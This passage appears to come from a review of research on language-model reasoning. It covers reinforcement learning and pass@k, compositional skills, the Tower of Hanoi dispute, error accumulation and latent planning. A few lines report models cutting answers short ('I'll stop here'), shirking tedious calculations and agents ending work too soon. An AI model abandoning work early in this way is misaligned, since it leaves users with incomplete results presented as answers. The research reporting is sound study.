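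Pang and Wang then trained a second model on a mixture of problems, half of which used functions with only one possible input for each output, such as adding 3 to every digit. These problems look less like the harder tests, which all ask for several answers, but the second model used derivation nearly twice as often on those tests and scored much higher. Cutting the first model's token limit in training from 8,000 to 5,000 also led it to use derivation more, presumably because long lists of guesses no longer fit.

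The model used derivation most often when three quarters of the problems had a single answer, but it scored lower than with an even mixture. It had been trained less on producing several answers, and it made arithmetic mistakes.

The first model seems disinclined to derive answers rather than unable to, since it clearly could on easier problems. A probe of its activations supports this reading, because it could predict at the very start of the model's reasoning whether the model would derive or enumerate. For the second model, the prediction worked only after the model had gone through the function's code. The first model may therefore have settled on a strategy before looking at the problem. But the functions that change the length may also require a kind of derivation it never learned. Asking it to work backwards digit by digit would test this more directly.

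### Two successes in a hundred attempts

The dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities rests largely on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 of 100 attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%. To estimate pass@50, imagine drawing 50 of those 100 attempts at random. The draw misses only if both successes are among the 50 left out, and the chance of that is 50/100 × 49/99, or about 25%. Pass@50 is therefore about 75%. In general, for n attempts with c successes:

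pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Putting 2% into 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 64%, but this shortcut underestimates the true value on average.

One model can have a much higher pass@1 than another but a lower pass@50. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, while the trained model always solves six of them and never solves the other four. The trained model's pass@1 is 60%, compared with 10% for the base model. Its pass@50 is still 60%, but the base model's is more than 99%.

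Yue and colleagues reported this kind of crossing in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). On tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but base models overtook them when k was large. The base models already produced the trained models' successful lines of reasoning some of the time. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model find good answers more efficiently but often narrows the set of problems it can solve. Training on a stronger model's worked answers could introduce new patterns of reasoning.

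Lucky guesses are a problem on multiple-choice tests even when k is small, and they can also matter on other tests when k is large. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Guessing is a poor explanation for the programming results, though, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

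Other researchers replied that the training had been too short or too narrow. *ProRL* (2025), from a team at Nvidia, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual, on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The training limited how far the model could drift from a reference copy and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. The trained model beat its base model across a wide range of attempts per task, and it solved some tasks that the base model failed however many attempts it had. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2026) reports a similar result for programming problems that the base model never solved. Its training included a warm-up stage that gave partial credit for partly correct programs, and success came suddenly after a long stretch with almost none.

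The GRPO formula helps explain both sets of results. When rewards are only 1 or 0, the model learns from a problem only if some attempts succeed and others fail, so training mostly strengthens what the model already does occasionally. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, the model can still learn from partial credit or from practice on easier problems that use the same method.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. If training raises a model's success rate on a task from 2% to 90%, it has added an ability in the sense of reliable success, but has only brought out an existing one if an ability means being able to produce a correct answer at all. The definition would matter less if base models always had some success to build on, but *ProRL* and *RL Grokking Recipe* are evidence that they don't. Whether a base model appears never to solve a task also depends on how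 many attempts the researchers made, since a success rate of one in a million would look like zero in a thousand samples. For now, the best reading is probably that ordinary RLVR mostly brings out existing abilities, and that longer or better-designed training can sometimes add new ones.

### Skills learned apart and used together

New abilities might also come from combining old ones. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that learns skills separately can use them together. Their tasks involve data structures, the ways programs store information. In a single-skill task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a combined task, it must then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives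 [2, 5, 4, 3].

Two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct were trained for the same number of steps, one on single operations and the other on sequences of them. Training problems had sizes from 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30. The copy trained on single operations got better at those but improved little on sequences, while the copy trained on sequences got better at both.

The difference grew as the combinations became more complicated. Training on single operations still helped slightly when the task repeated one operation, but it helped little or not at all when the model had to alternate between inserting and deleting. Two other open models showed the same pattern. The hardest task was building a segment tree, which requires computing results for separate parts of a list and later merging them. Every version of the model was almost perfect at the individual operations, but on the whole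 task, the accuracy of the copy trained on single operations quickly fell to nearly zero as the lists got longer. The copy trained on whole trees did much better, though its accuracy also declined steeply.

He and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that errors accumulate over a long sequence, and the second is that practice on single operations doesn't cover the situations a sequence leads to. In the single-skill tasks, the experimenters supply a correct starting list, but the fifth operation in a sequence starts from whatever the model has produced so far.

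Each sequence also contains several operations, so the two copies of the model got unequal amounts of practice. That is unlikely to explain the segment-tree results, because both copies were already nearly perfect at the individual operations. As with Tong and colleagues' route-finding models, succeeding at every part of a task did not guarantee succeeding at the whole task.

However, He and colleagues cite earlier work by Yuan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills by applying string functions one inside another. The training seems to have to include the combined tasks. In a comparison on mixed sequences, reinforcement learning also handled larger problems better than training on worked examples did. It had no such advantage in Tong and colleagues' grid experiment. The difference may be because He and colleagues started from a general language model,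 which already had many ways of approaching a problem for the rewards to select from.

Results in mathematics are similar. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues built 40 problem generators, trained Qwen models on some kinds of problem and tested them on others. Reinforcement learning helped with harder versions of familiar problems, such as counting the rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practice on an eight-sided one, but the gains shrank as the problems got more complex. It helped much less when a problem required two skills the model had practised separately. An example is finding the common factor of two polynomials after practice at finding common factors of whole numbers and at solving polynomials.

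Reinforcement learning barely helped when the familiar method stopped being practical. In one set, the training problems ask how many different words a few letters can form, which the model can answer by going through the cases. The test problem asks for the number of words of length n from three letters, each available n − 1 times. The quick way is to count every possible word, 3ⁿ, and subtract the three that would use one letter n times. For n = 5, that gives 243 − 3 = 240. Going through the cases gets slower as n grows, but the models rarely switched to the quicker method. Sun and colleagues also found a failure of disposition in the leading models of the time, which sometimes failed complex problems because they were reluctant to carry out tedious calculations.

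### A skill learned in one style of answering

A skill can also depend on the style in which a model learned to answer. In an exploratory experiment, researchers tested this by training models on two tasks at once, each in a different style. For example, a model might learn to answer chess puzzles in bold type and questions about recent events in plain type. The researchers then asked for each task in the other style and measured the gap in performance. A gap of 0 meant the skill transferred completely, and 1 meant the model could no longer do the task.

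They chose tasks that the models initially did badly or could not do at all. In one, the model saw two symbols, looked up a number for each in a table, subtracted the smaller from the larger, and looked up the difference in a second table to find a colour. If the symbols stood for 7 and 3, it had to find the colour listed under 4. The tables changed every time. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, so the model had to learn that step from the training examples.

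For the table task and the questions about recent events, changing from bold to plain type, or from a hesitant tone to a confident one, made almost no difference, but changing from written reasoning to a bare answer did. As a model learned to answer the questions with reasoning, its score without reasoning fell steadily relative to its score with it, even though such questions require hardly any reasoning. The model had apparently come to rely on the extra text. This fits with how Liu and colleagues' household agent collapsed without written reasoning, though that agent was also trained without it.

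On chess, the hardest task, even a change of type or tone caused a substantial drop. Late in training, the model kept improving in the style it had learned while getting worse in the other. This might mean harder skills are more closely tied to the style in which a model learns them. But chess also differs from the other tasks in ways besides difficulty, such as having longer answers.

The researchers were cautious about these results. The tasks were artificial, and the training used example answers instead of reinforcement learning, which might behave differently. The models also often ignored the request to change style. They had learned to use a style with a particular task, so a model that had learned to answer one kind of question in bold kept doing so when the prompt asked for plain type. The researchers discarded results once compliance fell below half, which left very little data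 for some comparisons.

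## The Tower of Hanoi dispute and the length of a solution

The models in He and colleagues' study could carry out single operations almost perfectly and still fail long sequences of them, partly because errors accumulate. In 2025 researchers argued over whether accumulated errors also explain why reasoning models fail at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with a simple method and a very long solution. Researchers at Apple concluded that the models could not reason reliably beyond a certain level of difficulty. Critics replied that the models had the right method but made slips while writing out hundreds of moves, or stopped before the end. Later evidence mostly supports slips as the explanation for the Tower of Hanoi, but not for every puzzle Apple used.

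### Why ten disks need 1,023 moves

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes. At the start, all the disks are on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The largest disk can move only when all the others are out of its way on the spare peg. The player therefore has to move N − 1 disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk, then the N − 1 disks again. If T(N) is the smallest number of moves for N disks:

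T(N) = 2 · T(N − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1

Solving the puzzle with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. Five disks need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

Choosing the next move is easy with any number of disks. On every odd-numbered move, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction and wrapping from the last peg to the first. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A player who knows this rule never has to look ahead, but must keep track of where the disks are.

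### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the basic rules. Two were the Tower of Hanoi and Blocks World, a version of Blocksworld. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding into the single empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. The swap takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

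The researchers mainly compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and gave the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens and no tools. A simulator checked every move. An answer counted as correct if all its moves were legal and it reached the goal, even if a shorter solution existed.

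On small puzzles, the ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, both kinds of model scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Near the point of collapse, they began to write shorter ones, although the models were mostly well below their token limits. The decline was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret the decline as a limit on how far these models can scale up their reasoning.

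"The Illusion of Thinking" also reports tests in which the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle, either the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. The researchers expected this to help, because following a method should take much less computation than finding one. But the scores barely changed, and accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle sizes.

This result is less informative for Checker Jumping than for the Tower of Hanoi. The Hanoi algorithm was the recursive method above, which produces the right moves directly. The Checker Jumping algorithm tries possible moves in turn and backs up from dead ends, so a model following it still has to search for the solution.

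The position of the first wrong move also varied in unexpected ways. Claude sometimes got more than 100 moves into the ten-disk puzzle but went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks. It solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly, yet it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11, typically going wrong around move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models' training data may have included few of them.

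### The comment and the revised paper

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiments. Claude Opus wrote most of the first version of this comment, which assumed that a model had to write out the full list of moves at every stage of its reasoning. On that assumption, a model would run out of tokens at about seven disks.

Readers pointed out that the models don't do this with large puzzles. Instead, the models go straight to a single list of moves, at about ten tokens per move. At that rate, twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, within the limit of 64,000. Since most models collapsed before nine disks, the token limit alone can't explain the failures.

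In the corrected version, Lawsen therefore argues that the models stopped well short of the limit, perhaps because they misjudged how much more they could write. Lawsen cites outputs that a Twitter user obtained while repeating the experiment, including "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. The models wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the full list would have 32,767 moves. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a firm accuracy figure, and the models may have recalled the program, since it is a standard exercise. Even so, a model that can write the program has the method in some usable form, although it may not be able to carry out all the moves itself.

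Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether models can do the reasoning themselves. They compare a model with tools to a student who uses software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands. That is a fair reason to forbid tools, but it doesn't make a failure to write out the moves evidence that the model lacks a plan.

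Lawsen is most clearly right about River Crossing. The original experiments included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that held three people, which have no solution, and counted every answer to them as a failure. The revised paper removes these puzzles and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Shojaee and colleagues maintain that their main finding still holds, because the models mostly collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), another reply, notes that in this puzzle the models in Apple's experiments seldom produced more than five valid moves. The length of the solution can't explain errors that come so early.

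One of Claude's chains of thought suggests that it had trouble with the rules. With two actor-agent pairs, it considered sending both actors across together and leaving both agents behind. Claude treated this as a violation, but it is legal because neither actor is with an agent.

### No plan, poor execution or an early stop

A model that fails to solve the Tower of Hanoi might be unable to plan, might have a plan but carry it out unreliably, or might tend to stop before finishing the solution. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

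| Test | Unable to plan | Unreliable execution | Tendency to stop early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the method | Scores rise | Scores change little | Scores change little |
| Read the failed answers | No workable method from the start | A correct sequence, then a slip | Legal moves that break off before the goal |
| Ask for one move at a time | Many moves are wrong | Nearly all moves are right | Nearly all moves are right |
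| Insist on the complete list | Scores change little | Scores change little | Scores rise |

Apple's results are evidence that the models didn't fail the Tower of Hanoi for lack of a plan. Giving them the method didn't help, and a model with no workable method would be unlikely to get 100 moves right before its first error. In River Crossing, the models went wrong almost at once, so an inability to plan is a more plausible explanation there, though so is a misreading of the rules.

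Stopping early can't account for all the failures either. Apple's simulator found wrong moves far from the end of the solution, and an answer that merely stops early contains no wrong moves. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small model, on a seven-disk puzzle, which takes 127 moves. The model was correct up to move 22 and then made an illegal move. It continued with invalid moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, which is the number of moves six disks would need.

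Chains of thought get shorter near the collapse, which suggests that disposition plays some part, much as agents sometimes end real work too soon. A model that writes less reasoning has fewer chances to check its moves, so a tendency to stop reasoning early could also cause execution errors. Counting the failed answers that contain an illegal move and those that stop before the end would show how much each kind of failure matters.

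*LEAD* (2026) separates the errors more finely. It supplies the optimal strategy for both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and asks the model to write the position after every move. An evaluator can then tell whether the model chose the wrong move or chose the right move but recorded the new position wrongly.

Shojaee and colleagues accept that their models had trouble with execution, but they treat reliable execution as part of reasoning, while their critics treat it as a separate ability. Some of the dispute is therefore about what to call the failure, but the distinction matters in practice. A model that lacks a method needs to learn one, but a model that executes a method unreliably may only need a way to check its work or a program to run.

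### How small errors add up

If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes n moves with probability p^n. At 99.9% per move, the chance of completing 1,023 moves is 0.999^1023, or about 36%. The table shows how strongly the result depends on p.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
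| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

A small difference in how reliably models make each move can therefore separate a model that nearly always succeeds from one that almost never does, so a failure on ten disks is weak evidence about whether the model understands the puzzle.

But a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results well. A model that solves the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time would solve the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time if its error rate per move stayed the same. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time and the eight-disk puzzle almost never, so its error rate must have risen with the size of the puzzle or the length of the answer.

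Language models usually pick each token with some randomness, so an unlucky draw could also ruin a long answer. To check this, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness switched off. It collapsed at eight disks, whereas with randomness it still solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine, so unlucky draws are not the main cause. The model could still be making execution errors, because the token it rates most likely can be wrong.

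Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a reason why accuracy might drop so sharply. Attention is the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens matter for the next one. They assume that attention is slightly inaccurate, that the inaccuracies add up over a long text, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy on a task of length c is:

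accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r measures the noise per token and q is roughly the number of ways the output can plausibly go wrong. The function γ(s, x) is the integral of t^(s−1) · e^(−t) from 0 to x, and Γ(s) is the same integral taken to infinity. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

With q at 2 and r at 0.0001, accuracy is above 99.9% at length 30, about 63% at length 100 and about 11% at length 300. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 87% at length 30 and 25% at length 300. With accumulating noise, scores therefore stay near perfect for a long stretch and then fall steeply, which can look as though the model has suddenly lost the ability to reason.

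Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight kinds of task with about 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. It fitted many of the results closely, and much better than a constant error rate did, but it deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. The tests measured accuracy without examining the networks' internals, so they are stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the proposed cause.

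### Following a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed planning from the task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several common words. On every turn, they named one or more words, and the model had to add the corresponding numbers to a running total. If "apple" stands for 12 and "chair" for −5, the total is 12 after "apple" and 7 after "chair". The model doesn't have to decide what to do next or know anything that isn't in the prompt.

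Sinha and colleagues define a model's horizon as the number of steps at which its chance of a perfect run falls to a chosen level s. With a constant accuracy per step of p and no correction of mistakes, this is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing one of 693 steps. A gain that looks tiny on a single-step test can therefore let a model complete much longer tasks.

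In practice, accuracy per step did not stay constant. The first experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which received one word per turn and used no chain of thought. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task requires no extra knowledge.

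The models also became less accurate on each turn as the run went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so errors carried over from earlier turns alone do not explain the decline.

The decline might have happened because the conversation grew longer, or because the models were responding to their own earlier mistakes. To find out, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. When every earlier answer was correct, the largest ordinary models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect even at turn 100. Their accuracy at that turn fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

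The researchers call this self-conditioning. They think it follows from training on next-token prediction, which teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has begun. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, which may be why making models larger did not solve the problem.

Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought on each turn did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less inclined to continue the pattern of earlier answers. Their chains of thought did not refer back to those answers, so they may also have avoided the effect by working out each turn from scratch. Hiding most of the earlier conversation helped ordinary models too, but asking models to check their previous answers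 had mixed results.

The researchers then gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could not manage more than six words. Reasoning models did far better:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
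| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Addition is a lenient test because a network could in principle add many numbers in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with two-by-two matrix multiplication, which is harder to do in parallel, and found a similar difference between models with and without a chain of thought.

They also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed agents. They estimated that something like it appeared in 48% of the failures in the simulated household ALFWorld, 33% in a simulated web shop, and 20% in GAIA, a test of general assistants. These figures depend on subjective judgements about which step was wrong.

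The chain-of-thought result can be reconciled with Apple's finding that reasoning models still collapsed, because the Qwen3 models reasoned anew before each addition, while the models Apple tested had to write hundreds of moves in one list. Self-conditioning could still occur within such a list, since each new move follows all the earlier ones. Editing errors into a half-finished list of Hanoi moves would test whether it does.

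### A million moves, one at a time

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, without the rest of the history, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position.

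The system asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the chance that the right answer first gets k votes ahead is:

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At 99.9% accuracy per move, sampling each move only once would leave practically no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.

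Voting works this well only if the model's errors are largely independent. In two runs over 10,000 positions, the model never got the same position wrong twice. By contrast, Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly in their task, possibly because all the samples followed the same long history and so tended to share its errors.

In Meyerson and colleagues' tests, error rates per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. The execution account predicts this, since choosing a move is no harder with 20 disks than with five. The result is strong evidence that long lists of moves, not hard decisions, cause the failures in the Tower of Hanoi. But the prompt supplied the method, and the software divided the task, carried the position forward and counted the votes. By Harding and Sharadin's rule of thumb, the model with these additions is probably a new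 system, so its success doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini could solve the puzzle alone.

### Newer models on long problems

The results for Apple's puzzles and the running totals come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The best evidence about newer models comes from Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests, where Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without tools, rivalled classical planners. In the same tests, the older GPT-5 wrote a valid elevator plan with more steps than the ten-disk solution. A general ceiling of a few hundred moves is therefore no longer plausible, though an elevator plan may be easier to keep track of than a stack of disks.

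Length still causes failures when models can't use tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on circuit problems that need more reasoning steps as the circuits get deeper. On deep circuits, accuracy was 1% without tools and 88% when the models could write and run code. All the requests without tools ran to completion, so technical faults don't explain the low score. The gain suggests that the models could often work out a procedure that they could not reliably carry out themselves.

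## Planning inside the network before anything is written

In the Tower of Hanoi tests, researchers could check a model's plan by reading its list of moves. Other plans exist only in a model's activations. For example, a model completing a rhyme might select the last word of a line before writing the first. Researchers have found such latent plans in several networks. In the language models they have examined, these plans usually extend only a few words or steps ahead, and some models do the same tasks without them.

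### Decoding a future word, then changing it

Researchers usually look for a latent plan in two steps. They first try to predict a later word or move from earlier activations, often with a probe. They then alter those activations to see whether the output changes accordingly.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires two kinds of causal evidence for planning, because a probe can predict a model's later output even when the model has not planned it. For example, if a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but counting in twos takes no planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

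A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next either way, so this would be only forward planning. In backward planning, the later word also affects the words written before it. This is closer to choosing present steps by their later consequences, though it doesn't require the model to compare several possible futures.

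Some of the early evidence came from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that Jenner and colleagues (2024) found representations in the program's network of the best moves up to three ply ahead, where a ply is one player's turn. The network had learned this look-ahead in training.

The best-known case in a language model comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Lindsey and colleagues examined in 2025. They studied features, which are patterns of activation that each respond to one recognizable concept, such as a particular word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote any of that line, so it had two possible endings available at once. When the researchers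 suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. This changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, so the model was planning backward from the ending.

### Rhymes that a network stores but does not use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They had the models complete couplets that began with lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. On ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from token frequency. The probes did far better on the couplets, where the rhyme came eight tokens after the line break on average. The signal at the line break was stronger in larger models.

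Ma and Rui then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They took the activations at the line break of a couplet with a different rhyme and inserted them at the line break of the original. If the model relies on the rhyme stored there, its second line should end with the other rhyme. This happened in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although the probes had found the rhyme there too. Those two models switched rhymes only when Ma and Rui patched the last word of the first line. The models apparently got the rhyme from "fright" while writing the second line, which requires no plan at the line break.

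Researchers using only probes might have concluded that all three models plan. The figure for Gemma is uncertain because it comes from five pairs of couplets, and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text.

They measured whether the rhyme changed, but not whether the rest of the line led up to the new rhyme. Gemma may have copied the sound of "fright" to the line break without choosing a word such as "night". By Hanna and Ameisen's definitions, that would be at most forward planning.

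### "An accountant" and "1 dog"

Hanna and Ameisen tested for backward planning more directly in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used sentences in which a short word depends on a later one. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" because the word after it is "accountant". Since "a" is more common, a model should prefer "an" only if it already represents "accountant" as the word to come. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

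The models had features for "accountant" that were active before they wrote "a" or "an". Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five greatly improved accuracy on the cases the models had got wrong. The multiplication also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that they had a weaker version of the same mechanism. Neither change had much effect on sentences that required "a", probably because a model that writes "a" by default doesn't need a plan to get them right.

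There are two simpler explanations. The "accountant" feature might raise the probability of "an" directly, without any intermediate step. But the effects became much weaker when the researchers held the model's other features fixed. Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. But the models also planned in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", and "is 1 dog" is unlikely to be a single unit. Smaller models sometimes worked out the right number but did not use it to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

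Couplets gave weaker results. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they did not suit the new rhyme any better. When the researchers removed the last word and steered the model towards the new rhyme again, it produced that rhyme about as often after the original words as after the altered ones. The models planned forward but showed little sign of planning backward, that is, choosing earlier words to suit the rhyme. Near the end of the second line, they usually retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line, which fits Ma and Rui's result for Qwen3.

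In a minority of couplets, the largest model had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", shortly before it wrote "in the night". Boosting such features while the models continued short stories sometimes led them to write whole phrases that fitted the word, and this happened more often in larger models. This is planning a few words ahead rather than a whole line.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that latent planning appears late because it is hard to learn, so a model first improves its predictions in simpler ways. Ordinary training also reduces the pressure to plan. If the model would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own output, so it may encourage more planning, but Hanna and Ameisen did not test this. Size can't be the whole explanation,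 because Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B but, unlike Gemma, did not use the rhyme stored at the line break.

### Planning and improvising in one model

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but they found no sign of a plan and call this improvisation. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word.

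Their test for planning starts with a feature that promotes some later token. Suppressing the feature must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. They applied the test to 60 short Python exercises from MBPP that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B had solved. The model planned on 13 exercises and improvised on 11, and the other 36 were classified as neither.

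One exercise asks for a program that sorts pairs, such as a school subject and a mark, by the second item. Python counts from zero, so the program needs the number 1 to pick out the mark. A feature for that "1" was already active when the model was about to write the comma after the list's name. The comma was needed only to introduce the instruction containing the "1". Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

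A feature for "1" influenced the choice of a comma, which is more informative than the disappearance of the "1" itself, which adds little to this evidence because a closed bracket leaves no place for it. Strong suppression can also break a model, and some of the altered runs produced nonsense. The researchers excluded those cases, as well as cases in which the later token already appeared in the prompt.

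The researchers then compared the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B with its base version. The base version solved all 11 exercises on which the tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version had planned. The comparison favours the tuned version because the researchers chose only exercises that it could solve. The samples are also small.

The base model failed an exercise that asks for the nth tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. The correct formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, which gives 10 for three layers. The model's activations promoted the "2" in this formula, but they also promoted a minus sign from a wrong formula, 1 + 2(n − 1), which gives 5. The model wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, it wrote the correct one.

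In another exercise, the models had to find the largest number that a list of digits can form. The tuned version planned to sort the digits, but the base model planned towards the token "max", never sorted them and failed. So a wrong answer can come from a plan with the wrong target, even though an evaluator who saw only the answer might conclude that the model hadn't planned. Nainani and colleagues think instruction tuning mainly helps a model choose between plans it could already form.

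### How far ahead the activations reach

Two further studies measured how far ahead models plan. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-32B while it wrote a chain of thought on 12 kinds of task. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these tasks by reinforcement learning, to see how much a specialist would plan. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the next few tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer.

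In one task, Parity, the model must say whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. After Qwen3-32B had counted every digit but the last, predictions of its answer were 51% accurate, no better than a coin toss. After the last digit, they were 94% accurate. Accuracy jumped in the same way for the specialist model.

Answers to common-sense and general-knowledge questions were often partly predictable from the first few tokens. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped the chain of thought. Xu, Yu and colleagues conclude that the early predictions reflect a rough impression rather than a worked-out plan.

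The activations also seemed to predict the length of the reasoning on Parity, but longer sequences take longer to count. The predictions were poor on another task, where the length of the reasoning depended on the path between two points instead of the size of the input.

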